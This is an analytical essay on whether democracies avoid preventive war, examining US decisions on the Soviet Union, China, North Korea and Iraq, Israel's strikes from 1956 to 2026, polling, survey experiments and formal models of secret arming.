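The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 revived the idea of preventive war. Defence Secretary Louis Johnson favoured it in private. On 25 August Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, called for it in a speech in Boston. *What Are We Waiting For?* describes how he praised the American revolutionaries as "aggressors for freedom" who had started a war in a holy cause. A few days later General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if given the order, and he lost his post.

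According to the text printed in the Wanganui Chronicle's *No War Unless Russia Wills* (1950), Truman said on 1 September that aggressive or preventive war was "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries". He was repairing damage done by his own officials, so the speech is weaker evidence of his motives than a private remark would be. In the same speech, published by the Truman Library (1950), he called the appeasement of dictators "the sure road to world war". Truman used the history of appeasement to justify resisting an invasion that was already under way, whereas Begin later used it to defend striking early.

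Opinion polls suggest that Truman's view was popular. In an August 1954 Gallup poll, 76% of respondents disagreed that the United States should go to war with Russia "now while we still have the advantage" in nuclear weapons, and 13% agreed. That October, 64% expected a major war sooner or later. Many Americans must therefore have expected a war but still opposed starting it while the United States had the advantage. Gallup did not ask why, and they may have feared for Soviet civilians, themselves, or both.

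### Eisenhower in private

President Dwight Eisenhower took preventive war more seriously than Truman seems to have done. In 1953, the year of the Soviet hydrogen bomb test, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might drive the country to war or dictatorship. Its leaders might then have to ask whether "our duty to future generations" required them to start the war at the best moment, so Eisenhower saw morality as a possible reason to attack.

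Eisenhower returned to the subject at least twice. According to Winston Churchill, when he suggested that the West might have to act before the Russians had as many bombs as America, Eisenhower replied that "it ought to be considered". On 24 June 1954 Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether the United States should get ready to fight the Soviet Union, adding that he had raised the question before and had never done so facetiously. Less than two months later he told reporters that preventive war was "an impossibility today" and that he wouldn't listen seriously to anyone who proposed it.

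By the end of 1954 Eisenhower had signed a policy paper rejecting preventive war. Silverstone finds three reasons for the decision and considers none of them moral. By then the Soviet Union could kill millions of Americans in retaliation. Eisenhower also did not know what anyone would do with the world after winning such a war. Finally, he thought it practically impossible to assemble Congress in secret to vote for one, an argument close to Kennan's. That obstacle exists only for a president who thinks he needs a vote from Congress, and Trump acted without one in 2026.

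The question about the world after victory may have been partly moral, and Dulles certainly objected on moral grounds, writing that no man should claim the power to decide that killing tens of millions of people would benefit humanity. But the president considered the option for more than a year without rejecting it on principle. The expected damage from retaliation is enough to explain why the United States did not attack in 1954, and doubt about winning is enough to explain why it did not attack before 1949. The moral explanation is strongest for 1950, but even then the government had military reasons to hold back.

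### How common preventive thinking was

According to Bunk, the conventional view is that the leading figures of Cold War policy considered preventive war "fundamentally un-American" and associated it with Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan. The historian Marc Trachtenberg disputes this. In *Historical Revisionism and George W. Bush*, Kitchen credits Trachtenberg's 2007 article in *Security Studies* with showing how prevalent discussion of preventive war was among American elites.

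In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012) review a book in which Trachtenberg republished the argument. Richard Betts reports that Trachtenberg began by assuming that preventive motives were rare and changed his mind during his research. Besides the Soviet debates, Trachtenberg cites Franklin Roosevelt, who in 1941 defended his undeclared naval war on Germany by saying that nobody waits for a rattlesnake to strike before crushing it, and John and Robert Kennedy, who considered invading Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. Trachtenberg concludes that George W. Bush differed from earlier presidents only in embracing the idea of preventive war "so overtly and so directly".

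Betts thinks Trachtenberg gives too little weight to the difference between preemption and prevention, and this objection weakens some of Trachtenberg's examples. Roosevelt's metaphor of a snake "poised to strike", for example, describes preemption. The historian Jost Dülffer objects that before Bush, striking first was a secondary option that was never carried out. That fairly describes policy toward the Soviet Union, but Trachtenberg's point is about what officials were willing to consider.

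Gentile offers a way to reconcile the two views. In this account, the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945 and influenced military planning, but leaders were often "cryptic" in advocating it because it offended an American ideal of never striking first. If so, the norm affected what officials said in public and may have led to Anderson's removal, but officials still discussed preventive war in secret. Trachtenberg also gives the norm some weight, and Silverstone lists him among the scholars who found that both strategy and moral objection kept the United States from attacking the Soviet Union.

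### China in 1963 and 1964, and North Korea in 1994

In June 1963 President Kennedy said that the United States "will never start a war" (quoted in Bacevich, *Tailors to the Emperor*). His administration and Lyndon Johnson's both discussed preventive strikes on China's nuclear facilities, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). American officials considered China extremist and irrational, and doubted that deterrence would work on it. Johnson's administration nevertheless let China test a bomb in October 1964. The article credits a State Department study with heading off an attack. Restraint also made strategic sense, because Washington did not foresee a major shift in the balance of power and had no effective way to carry out an attack. China was much weaker than the United States, so an attack would have fit Schweller's exception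 for weak opponents.

In 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, from which it could have extracted plutonium for bombs. Levy cites the American debate about striking its nuclear facilities as an example of how a state nearing the nuclear threshold can lead its adversaries to consider preventive action. President Bill Clinton's administration considered bombing Yongbyon, but North Korea, though poor and isolated, could have done great damage in response by attacking South Korea, where American troops were stationed and the capital was within range of North Korean artillery. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June and returned with an offer to freeze the programme, and the two governments signed an agreement that October. North Korea had made the kind of concession that Fearon describes, at least for a time.

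### Iraq and the question of motive

Like Silverstone, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Myth of Preemption* (2003) argues that the Bush administration mislabelled its Iraq policy "preemption", and the government's own intelligence supports that view. In October 2002, CIA director George Tenet told the Senate that Iraq appeared for now to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. The agency thought Iraq was most likely to use chemical or biological weapons if the United States attacked first. Senator John Warner, who sponsored the war resolution, admitted that nobody knew whether Iraq was six months or six years from a nuclear weapon, but he still considered waiting the riskiest option.

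The war therefore wasn't preemptive, but it may not have been preventive in Levy's sense either. A bomb would have taken Iraq across the nuclear threshold and made any later war in the Gulf more dangerous for American troops and allies. But the United States was enormously stronger than Iraq, and Levy pointed out in 1987 that a state with that kind of advantage has little to fear from a weak rival's growth.

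There were other motives too. Robert Jervis identifies four elements of Bush's doctrine, and preventive war is part of only one. The others are a belief that a state's regime shapes its foreign policy and that the time was right to transform world politics, a willingness to act alone, and a conviction that peace required American primacy. Jervis thought the doctrine was real, but admitted that it might be mostly a rationale for overthrowing Saddam Hussein.

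The administration's treatment of North Korea adds to the doubt. Record (2003), a former Senate committee staff member, observed that the administration inferred Iraq's intentions from its weapons but assumed that North Korea's intentions were relatively benign. If its main concern was hostile states with nuclear weapons, it should have worried at least as much about North Korea, whose programme was further along. The administration may have cared more about Saddam than about weapons, or it may have chosen the target that was easier to attack. Prevention was an important motive in 2003, but the case that it was the primary one is weaker than for Israel's attack on Iran in 2025.

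### The debate in Congress

The House of Representatives authorised the Iraq war by 296 votes to 133 in October 2002, and the Senate by 77 to 23. Silverstone used the transcripts of both debates to record the reasons each member gave. His data are unusually complete, because 95% of senators and 84% of the representatives who voted also explained their positions.

He found real moral resistance, but only from a minority. Of the House members who spoke, 23% rejected preventive war on principle, and they made up 70% of the speakers against the resolution. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader, said in August that an unprovoked attack would not be consistent with "what we have been as a nation", but he later voted for the resolution.

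In the Senate, 22 members spoke against preventive war as a strategy. According to a later summary published by the Carnegie Council, these senators refused to approve the war, but by Silverstone's own count nine of them voted for it, including John Kerry, Hillary Clinton and Joe Biden. Senator Richard Durbin proposed an amendment that would have allowed force only against an "imminent threat", so that the resolution authorised preemption rather than prevention. The amendment won 30 votes, and eight of its supporters then voted to authorise the war without that condition.

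Concern about terrorism seems to have persuaded many waverers. Among the war's supporters, 71% in the House and 68% in the Senate cited the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the danger that Iraq would arm terrorists. Only about a quarter in each chamber cited Iraq's weapons alone. The attacks had made Americans both angry and frightened, as Brodie thought they had to be before they would support bold action.

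The vote is stronger evidence against Schweller's explanation than anything in Israel's record. Legislators debated the war in public, many of them raised the moral objection he describes, and large majorities authorised it anyway. He could reply that many members thought they were responding to an earlier attack on the country. But he would then have to accept that leaders can avoid the restraint whenever they can connect a new war to a past attack.

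### What Americans told pollsters

In June 2002, 66% of Americans preferred deterrence to "preemptive strikes" for protecting the country, and 25% preferred the strikes, according to Pew Research Center's *Domestic Concerns Will Vie with Terrorism in Fall* (2002). Silverstone treats this as a preference for deterrence over preventive war, but the question used the administration's word, "preemptive." In the same poll, 63% said that such strikes would be effective. Respondents thought both policies could work and preferred deterrence, which is a much weaker view than finding the strikes repulsive.

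When pollsters asked about Iraq by name, support for using force to remove Saddam never fell below 50% between November 2001 and January 2003. It depended heavily on the circumstances. In January 2003, 68% favoured force if allies joined in but only 26% if they did not. Support fell from 68% to 43% if the question mentioned thousands of American casualties, as Schweller's argument about costs would predict, though expected casualties reduce support for other kinds of war too. The evidence of a power shift also mattered:

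| What inspectors might find in Iraq (January 2003) | Favour force | Oppose force |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weapons of mass destruction | 76% | 17% |
| A hidden ability to make them easily | 46% | 47% |
| No weapons, but Iraq can't prove it has none | 29% | 63% |
| No weapons, but inspectors can't be sure | 28% | 62% |

Most respondents would support war over weapons that Iraq already had, but not over the mere possibility of them. The administration wanted support for war without proof, and Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that the country could not wait for it. The United States invaded in March 2003 even though inspectors had not found such weapons. Answers to hypothetical questions like these may be a poor guide to what a public will accept once its government has decided.

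Fear of terrorism explained support for the war better than fear of Iraqi weapons did. Even among the war's opponents, 70% believed that Iraq had nuclear weapons or was close to having them. The best predictors of support were the beliefs that Saddam had helped the September 11 attackers and that a war would help against terrorism. Much of the public's support rested on the false belief that Saddam had played a role in those attacks, which 79% of the war's supporters held.

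Silverstone ran his own national survey in November 2003, after the invasion. In general terms, 76% of respondents agreed that the United States should not attack states that pose no imminent threat. But when a question specified that a country was developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, 50% supported force and 43% opposed it. For an Iran suspected of developing nuclear weapons, the figures were 47% and 43%. Conservatives were much more willing than liberals to use force in every scenario, so the public had no single attitude that leaders could follow.

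Even after the failure to find Iraqi weapons, most Americans still thought preemptive force was often or sometimes justified, according to a July 2004 poll reported by The Washington Times (2004). Pew's associate director warned that this didn't mean they approved of Bush's handling of Iraq. Hillary Clinton later promised that as president she would not hesitate to use force if Iran pursued a nuclear weapon. According to Military Strategy Magazine, the idea provoked almost no debate.

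### Hard targets and an easy one

American presidents held back from attacking the Soviet Union, China and North Korea, but attacked Iraq. The first three were not equally strong, but the Soviet Union and North Korea could both have inflicted heavy losses if attacked, and an attack on China had little chance of success. Iraq, after a lost war and a decade of sanctions, looked like an easy target. Schweller's exception for weak opponents would fit these cases better if it applied to opponents that seem unable to hit back. Bush's refusal to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007 still wouldn't fit, but by then he had been badly wrong about Iraq.

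The pattern supports the great-power claim, at least as a description. The Soviet Union was the only challenger of roughly equal strength, some American officials badly wanted to stop its rise by force, and two presidents decided against it. But this is only one rivalry. Silverstone adds that a preventive war would have meant killing Soviet civilians with nuclear weapons, in greater numbers than any dictator had planned for in a preventive war, and that no dictatorship has started a nuclear preventive war. A Soviet-style government in Washington might also have decided against war.

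The 2003 invasion of Iraq adds little to the Sinai Campaign as evidence against the absolute claim, because the main motive for the invasion is harder to establish. The American decisions not to wage preventive war would support the probabilistic claim only if authoritarian governments facing equally dangerous enemies had attacked more often.

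## What statistics, surveys and rival explanations show

A test of the probabilistic claim has to include attacks that governments considered but did not make. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) provides a suitable list for one kind of power shift, a state's progress toward its first nuclear weapon. The list covers 1941 to 2000 and includes every case they found of a country striking, or seriously considering striking, nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons.

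### Attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another state's nuclear programme if they had fought that state before, if it was highly autocratic, and if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. These conditions all concern the target or its relations with the attacker, whereas Schweller's claim is about the attacker's own form of government.

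The attacks themselves are few enough to sort by hand. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes those made up to 2007. Counting each campaign once gives eight:

| Attacker | Target | Date | During open war between them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and its allies | Germany (in occupied Norway) | 1942–44 | Yes |
| Iran | Iraq | 1980 | Yes |
| Israel | Iraq | 1981 | No |
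| Iraq | Iran | from 1984 | Yes |
| United States | Iraq | 1991 | Yes |
| United States | Iraq | 1993 | No |
| United States and Britain | Iraq | 1998 | No |
| Israel | Syria | 2007 | No |

Democracies carried out six of the eight campaigns, including all four outside open war. The two dictatorships on the list, Iran and Iraq, bombed each other's reactors while already at war. Israel carried out only two campaigns, one of them before 2000, but Fuhrmann calls both "bolt from the blue" raids. The 1993 American strike punished Iraq for obstructing inspectors. The June 2025 attack on Iran would be a ninth campaign and Israel's third.

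This list doesn't support the idea that democracies are more reluctant to attack, but it doesn't refute it either, because it doesn't show how often each kind of government had a rival to fear and the aircraft to reach it. Both kinds also held back from attacks they had considered. Egypt cancelled its planned raid on Israel in 1967, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant. Among democracies, India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved one raid, but India called it off at the last minute.

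Fuhrmann and Kreps also conclude that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation deters states from attacking. But Fuhrmann's own case histories suggest otherwise. American officials decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. Indian officials feared that "the international community would condemn us".

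Part of the explanation may be that the study's outcome combines attacks with serious consideration of them. A government that plans a raid and then abandons it counts the same as one that carries it out. If voters, ministers or fear of retaliation restrain a government, they probably do so after it has begun to consider an attack. The combined outcome is therefore a poor test of Schweller's explanation.

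Every state whose nuclear program was attacked before it had nuclear weapons was a non-democracy. Britain, France, India and Australia all built or considered building the bomb without being attacked. Fuhrmann argues that rivals trust democracies more because courts and legislatures constrain their leaders. But Britain and France were also allies of the United States, so attacking their reactors would have been dangerous however they were governed.

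### Whom voters are willing to attack

A survey experiment can separate the effect of the target's regime from that of its alliances by changing one fact in an invented story. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks published the best-known example in 2013. American and British respondents read about a country close to developing nuclear weapons, which was randomly described as a democracy or a non-democracy. They then said whether they would support a military strike on it.

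Support for an attack was lower in both countries when the target was a democracy, by 0.40 points on a five-point scale in the American sample of 1,271 people. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, recall that the target's regime affected both how threatening people found the target and how they judged the morality of attacking it.

The experiment tests which states democracies are willing to attack. Every respondent lived in a democracy and only the target's regime varied, so it does not test whether democracies are less willing than other states to attack. The result fits the part of Schweller's model in which a democracy accommodates a democratic challenger. It fits his moral argument less well, because he expects citizens to object to preventive war as such, whereas the strength of these respondents' objections depended on the target's regime.

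The preference may not be unique to democracies. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* reports a large survey experiment in China, where the public showed the same reluctance to use force against democracies. Elected leaders may have more reason to act on such a preference, but the experiments don't measure that.

Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, repeated the experiment in seven democracies, including Israel, with about 3,000 people in each. They simplified the story so that the invented country was never an ally or a major trading partner. The supplement to *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* gives the results:

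| Country | Average support for a strike (1 to 5) | Change when the target is a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 3.99 | −0.33 |
| India | 3.75 | −0.01 |
| United States | 3.42 | −0.24 |
| Nigeria | 3.33 | −0.09 |
| Brazil | 3.01 | −0.21 |
| Germany | 2.59 | −0.24 |
| Japan | 2.33 | −0.10 |

Israelis were the most willing to strike and also drew the sharpest distinction between democracies and other states. In India and Nigeria, the target's regime made no statistically detectable difference to willingness to strike. If half the respondents in each country read about each type of regime, Israelis' average willingness to strike a democracy was about 3.8, higher than Americans' average of about 3.5 for striking an autocracy.

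The 1.66-point gap between Israel and Japan is five times the effect of the target's regime in Israel. People in democracies evidently differ widely in how they view a preventive strike. Israelis also scored highest of the seven publics on an index of support for democratic norms, so there is no sign here that supporting those norms makes a public averse to striking first. They scored almost exactly the same as Americans on general hawkishness. Perhaps they were more willing to strike because many of them pictured Iran when they read the story. The question was about bombing nuclear sites, and people might answer differently about a war.

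The most recent dispute over these experiments is about race. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025) argued in *Separate but Unequal* that Americans assume a democracy is mostly white, and that this assumption accounts for their reluctance to attack it. Tomz and Weeks reanalysed the data and found that specifying the target's race changed the effect of democracy only from −0.31 to −0.25, a difference well within chance. In a second, larger survey, describing the country as nonwhite seemed to weaken the effect, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. Their reply is fairly convincing, but the dispute is still about which countries voters would be reluctant to attack.

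### Popular wars and winnable wars

Schweller expects voters to keep democracies out of preventive wars, whereas Reiter and his co-author Allan Stam expect voters to keep them out of wars they might lose. In their theory, an elected leader who starts a war and loses it will probably lose office, and so attacks only when confident of winning. A free press and officers promoted on merit also give that leader better estimates of the odds. A dictator can use repression to stay in power after a defeat, and so can take bigger risks.

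This theory allows a democracy to fight a preventive war against an enemy it expects to beat. Reiter cites evidence that democracies become more likely to start conflicts as the balance of power moves in their favour. If that is right, Schweller's exception for weak opponents covers most of the wars that democracies would want to start anyway.

The theory rests on democracies' record of winning. Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, recalculated that record from the standard data and found that democracies had won 23 of the 28 wars since 1815 that did not end in a draw, or 82%. He thinks this is weak evidence that democracy helps states win. The data count the Second World War as a single victory for the democracies, although Germany defeated several of them in 1940. In other wars, a democracy overwhelmed a much weaker enemy, or an undemocratic partner supplied most of the winning alliance's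 strength.

Desch repeatedly tests the theory on Israel because a small democracy that wins against the odds should be an easy case for it. Israel's four counted victories make little difference to the total, since democracies won 19 of the other 24 wars, or 79%. In a later book, he objected that a few leaders had made Israel's decisions to go to war in secret, so voters could not have been the reason it chose its wars well.

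Reiter responds with evidence from votes and polls. By his account, the cabinet approved the 1967 attack on Egypt by 12 votes to 2. Moshe Dayan had joined the cabinet as defence minister because the public wanted him, and news of his appointment led organisers to cancel a mass protest in Jerusalem.

Reiter describes a cabinet that repeatedly refused Ariel Sharon's plans for Lebanon. In December 1981, cabinet opposition kept his plan for a large invasion from coming to a vote, and ministers also rejected a bombing campaign that he hoped would draw Israel into a wider war. On 10 May 1982 the cabinet approved a reduced plan by 11 to 7, but Menachem Begin thought the majority was too small and did not carry out the plan. After a gunman shot Israel's ambassador in London, ministers voted 14 to 2 for the invasion. Reiter adds that Sharon then got the cabinet's approval for the main steps beyond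 the original limit.

Begin's refusal to act on a vote of 11 to 7 among his ministers is good evidence that he wanted political cover, as Reiter's theory predicts. It is weaker evidence that the public restrained him, because the split was within the government. Reiter also cites a June 1982 poll in which 77% of Israelis called the war definitely justified and another 16% called it justified with reservations. The invasion had already begun, so these answers may partly reflect people rallying behind their army. Approving each escalation didn't give the ministers much control. Sharon's deputy, Mordechai Zippori, warned them that the plan would lead to war with Syria, and they ignored him.

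Alexander Downes challenged the theory in 2009 using the Vietnam War. He argued that President Lyndon Johnson escalated in 1965 knowing that the odds of success were poor. Johnson feared for America's reputation, but domestic politics also pushed him toward war, because he feared that withdrawal would expose him to political attacks and endanger his domestic programme. Downes acknowledged that such cases might be uncommon.

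Reiter replies that the public knew the odds too. In an August 1965 poll, only 14% expected an American victory. He thinks voters will accept a riskier war when the stakes seem high enough. That is plausible, but it makes the theory a weaker reason to expect democracies to avoid preventive war. Leaders who want such a war nearly always say that national survival is at stake, and the Israeli polls of 2025 suggest that voters may well believe them.

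One of Reiter's cases is important to Schweller's claim, although Reiter was arguing about something else. In April 1920, Poland invaded Ukraine with about 52,000 soldiers to fight Soviet Russia. Polish leaders feared that Soviet Russia would grow stronger after winning the Russian Civil War and then attack Poland, which Reiter describes as a commitment problem. Poland had an elected parliament, whose foreign affairs committee had approved the alliance with Ukraine on which the invasion was based.

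If the Polish attack was preventive, Israel is not the only small democracy to start a preventive war, and Poland attacked a far larger state. But almost every part of that description is open to dispute. Desch considers the Polish leader, Jozef Pilsudski, a dictator and doubts that anyone can say who started the war. Poland also wanted territory, and it had intelligence that Soviet forces in the west had grown fivefold since January, which would make the attack look partly preemptive.

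### What leaders believe about nuclear weapons

Rachel Whitlark, in *All Options on the Table* (2021), focuses on individual leaders instead of institutions. She argues that leaders take office with different beliefs about how dangerous nuclear proliferation is and whether a particular adversary can be deterred once it has nuclear weapons. Leaders who think proliferation is very dangerous and doubt that the adversary can be deterred consider preventive force, and the others mostly don't. Her evidence comes from five American presidents, from Kennedy to George W. Bush, and three Israeli prime ministers, Begin, Yitzhak Shamir and Ehud Olmert.

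Unlike regime type, this approach can explain why leaders of the same democracy disagree about the same reactor, as Begin and Shimon Peres did over Osirak.

Beliefs explain timing much less well, since Benjamin Netanyahu had feared an Iranian bomb for many years before he attacked in 2025. Leaders' prior beliefs are also hard to establish, because a leader who has decided to attack has a strong incentive to describe the enemy as impossible to deter. Elections also help determine which leader's beliefs shape policy. If Israelis had replaced Begin with Peres shortly before the June 1981 strike on Osirak, Israel might not have bombed the reactor that summer.

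### Weapons programmes that outsiders cannot see

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), give regime type no role. Most models of preventive war, including the earlier two-period illustration, assume that one state will simply grow stronger. Debs and Monteiro point out that most large, rapid power shifts come from a decision to arm. They ask how the outcome depends on whether the other side can observe that decision.

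1. Suppose the rival can see everything. If the power shift would hurt it more than a war would, it attacks any state that starts to arm. The other state knows this and doesn't arm, so there is no war.
2. Now suppose the rival can't tell. The other state is tempted to arm in secret and present the new weapon as an accomplished fact.
3. The rival knows about this temptation, so it can't safely ignore weak or ambiguous evidence.
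4. It therefore sometimes attacks without proof, and some of the states it attacks were not arming.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a successful secret programme transfers 0.5 from the rival to the arming state. Running the programme lowers the arming state's payoff by 0.35, and a preventive attack, which always stops the programme, lowers the rival's payoff by 0.2. In any stable outcome, neither side's choice is certain. If the rival never attacked, the other state would always arm. If the rival always attacked, the other state would lose by arming and so would not arm, which would leave the rival no reason to attack.

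The two sides are in balance when neither can do better by changing its behaviour. The rival is indifferent between attacking and waiting when the chance that the other state is arming, multiplied by 0.5, equals 0.2, which means a 40% chance of arming. The other state is indifferent about arming when its chance of escaping attack, multiplied by 0.5, equals 0.35, which means it escapes 70% of the time and the rival attacks 30% of the time. Because the other state arms only 40% of the time, 60% of the attacks hit a state that was not arming.

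If the rival loses only 0.1 by attacking, the chance that the other state is arming falls to 20%, and eight in ten attacks are mistaken. In their fuller model, Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that isn't building weapons. Their main example is Iraq in 2003.

The argument also fits much of the dispute over Iran in 2025, when inspectors lacked the access they needed and Israeli and American intelligence disagreed. It fits the 1956 war less well, because Egypt had announced its arms deal.

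Regime type could come back into the model through the cost of attacking. Suppose voters raise a democracy's cost of preventive attack from 0.2 to 0.3. In the simple version, the democracy still attacks 30% of the time, but its rival now arms 60% of the time because an attack must be worth more to the democracy to justify the higher cost. The democracy stops attacking only when the cost exceeds 0.5. Real governments don't make these decisions at random, but the result is a reason for caution about statistics, because democracies could dislike preventive war much more than dictatorships do and still fight it just as often.

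### How much a few cases can show

Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate for past conflict is imprecise because such events are rare. The coefficient is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If this is a logit coefficient, as is common for yes-or-no outcomes, past violence multiplies the odds of an attack, or of serious thought about one, by about 17, with a 95% range from about 2.4 to 124. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code and got the same figures, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of which episodes to include.

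Even in a large data set with an entry for every pair of states in every year, most of the evidence about attacks comes from a few episodes, because nearly all the entries record no attack. Those episodes also aren't independent, since Iraq was the target in five of the eight campaigns listed above.

The great-power claim rests on so few rivalries that even a record of no attacks by democracies could be due to chance. Suppose that governments of every kind attack one time in four when they fear a rival's rise. The chance that five democracies in that position would all hold back is then about 24%, and the chance that ten would is about 6%.

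With so few cases, one country can reverse a finding. Reiter cites a study by Brian Lai of secret military mobilisation during international crises. Lai found that democracies other than Israel were significantly less likely than other kinds of states to mobilise in secret, while Israel was more likely to.

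## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether Israel is a fair test

The table below compares Israel's decisions with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which Congress debated openly beforehand. Several entries on motive could reasonably have been decided differently.

| Decision | Feared power shift the main motive? | War threshold reached? | Who consented, who restrained | Strength of the target | Main ally |
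|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956: Israel attacks Egypt | Probably, alongside territorial aims | Yes | Prime minister commits first, cabinet approves a day before | Israel's strongest enemy | France and Britain join in, the United States objects afterwards |
| 1967: Israel attacks Egypt | One motive among several | Yes | Cabinet waits, then votes for war | Stronger on paper with its allies, about equal by other counts | United States asks for delay in May |
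| 1981: Osirak reactor, Iraq | Yes | No | Cabinet approves in principle, Begin controls the rest | Weaker, and busy fighting Iran | United States lets its earlier objections lapse |
| 1982: PLO in Lebanon | Probably not | Yes, but listed as a war with Syria | Cabinet approves a limited invasion, the army goes further | Much weaker | United States had arranged the ceasefire |
| 2007: Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Yes | No | Security cabinet votes after weeks of meetings | Weaker | United States declines to strike but does not object |
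| 2010–12: no attack on Iran | Yes | No attack | Army and Mossad chiefs, then ministers, hold back | Weaker, but able to retaliate forcefully | United States prefers sanctions |
| June 2025: Israel attacks Iran | Yes | Probably not by Correlates of War, yes by UCDP | Ministers approve, nobody restrains | Weaker, but able to do harm | United States favours talks, then joins in |
| February 2026: Israel and the United States attack Iran | Probably for Israel, unclear for the United States | Very probably | Trump acts without Congress, Israel's process is unclear | Weaker still, but able to close a strait | Joint attack |
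| 2003: United States invades Iraq | Important, perhaps not primary | Yes | Congress authorises it after open debate | Far weaker | Britain joins in, France and Germany object |

The attacks with the clearest preventive motive were mostly small, and the cases that were indisputably wars had mixed motives. A government that only wants to keep an enemy from getting a bomb can destroy a reactor and stop, but one that starts a large war usually wants something more. Quillette describes three of Israel's wars as planned attempts to "rearrange the regional order", and says that each turned out very differently than its planners expected.

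Israel's attack of June 2025 comes closest to combining a clear preventive motive with heavy fighting, but it probably falls short of the Correlates of War threshold for a war. Few of Israel's attacks have both had a clear preventive motive and been large enough to count as wars, so the claim that democracies never wage preventive war is easier to defend than it should be.

### Targets, decision-makers and allies

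No target was a democracy, but we can infer little about Israeli preferences from that, because Israel had no democratic rival nearby. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues 2026), which uses ratings by thousands of experts for the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), classifies Israel as the only democracy in the Middle East and North Africa. Survey experiments are better evidence of which countries Israeli voters would support attacking.

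Expected retaliation better distinguishes the attacks from the decisions to wait. Israel held back in the winter of 1955, when it could not protect its cities from Egyptian bombers, and attacked after France had promised fighters to defend them. It held back from Iran while Hezbollah could still retaliate in force, and attacked after crippling Hezbollah. Leaders can misjudge the retaliation they will face, as the closure of the Strait of Hormuz showed in 2026. But any sensible government, elected or not, weighs the risk of retaliation. Levy observes that weaker states of every kind rarely fight preventive wars against stronger rivals, with Japan in 1941 as the main exception.

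In Israel, a prime minister and a few colleagues usually settled on an attack and then won over or informed the rest of the cabinet. Formally, the full cabinet is the army's commander-in-chief, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, and can delegate many decisions to the smaller security cabinet. The evidence that involving more people would have stopped some of these attacks is poor. The security cabinet met about six times before the strike on Syria and approved it almost unanimously, while a group of only eight ministers could not find a majority for attacking Iran. The American Congress, the largest group involved in any of these decisions, voted for war in 2002.

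Opposition parties mostly supported the fighting once it had begun. In 1956 only the Communists opposed it, and in June 2025 the leading opposition politicians backed Netanyahu within days. Support for the Lebanon war broke down as it dragged on and the army went beyond the announced aim, and in 2026 both chambers of Congress eventually voted to end the war with Iran, which had also dragged on. An attack that is over in a few days gives opponents little time to organise, so a leader who expects a quick victory has less reason to fear them.

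The timing of Israel's attacks fits its allies' attitudes about as well as it fits the danger of retaliation. In 1955, in May 1967 and from 2010 to 2012, Israeli leaders expected an attack to cost them foreign support, and they waited. Before the attacks of 1981, 2007 and 2025, Washington stopped short of forbidding Israel to strike. In 1956 Ben-Gurion had the support of France and Britain but not of the United States. President Eisenhower publicly pressed Israel to leave the Sinai, including in a televised address, and his secretary of state threatened sanctions through the United Nations in February 1957 (Washington Institute, 2012).

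Levy would expect allies to matter this much, because the behaviour of other states affects the odds of winning. But an ally is also more likely to go along with an attack on an easy target, so the table can't separate the ally's influence from the target's weakness.

### Israel's standing as a democracy

If Israel was not a democracy, its wars can't refute a claim about democracies. Until 1966 the army governed most of Israel's Arab citizens, who could vote but needed permits to travel. Since 1967 Israel has also ruled Palestinians in the occupied territories who cannot vote in its elections.

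Researchers who study democracy and war have mostly relied on a database called Polity. It treats a state as a mature democracy if political participation is fully competitive, the executive is elected, and the chief executive faces substantial constraints (Geis and Wagner 2008, *From Democratic Peace to Democratic Distinctiveness*). Israel did well on the first criterion in 1956. Polity coded its elections as competitive from 1948 to 1966, according to *Israel*, a student essay by Mapes (2018). Polity lowered the rating for a time after the Six-Day War and again in 1981, after an unusually violent election.

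V-Dem rates Israel's early years lower. It distinguishes electoral democracies, which hold free and fair elections, from liberal ones, in which courts and parliament also limit the executive and the law protects everyone's civil liberties equally. All Israel News reports that V-Dem counts Israel as a liberal democracy only from 1966, the year military rule over Arab citizens ended. Israel lost that status in 2023. V-Dem, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, cited government attacks on the judiciary and declines in the transparency and predictability of the law.

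Nord and colleagues still class Israel as an electoral democracy, ranking it 48th of 179 countries on their liberal democracy index with a score of 0.59 out of 1. The United States, which lost its own status as a liberal democracy in 2025, ranks 51st with 0.57, and the gap between the two scores is smaller than the uncertainty in each. Cavari (2026), in *The Front No One Is Stopping*, notes that all five of V-Dem's main indices show Israeli democracy deteriorating, and that the decline on the liberal index is more sustained than in other OECD countries.

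Schweller's defenders could use these dates to restate his claim as one about *liberal* democracies. The best candidates for a preventive war in Israel's record are the attacks of 1956 and 2026, and both fall outside the years from 1966 to 2023, as does the attack of June 2025. By V-Dem's standard, the United States was no longer a liberal democracy either when it attacked Iran. The restated claim would not differ much from the original, because Schweller already required legal rights and economic freedom as well as elections.

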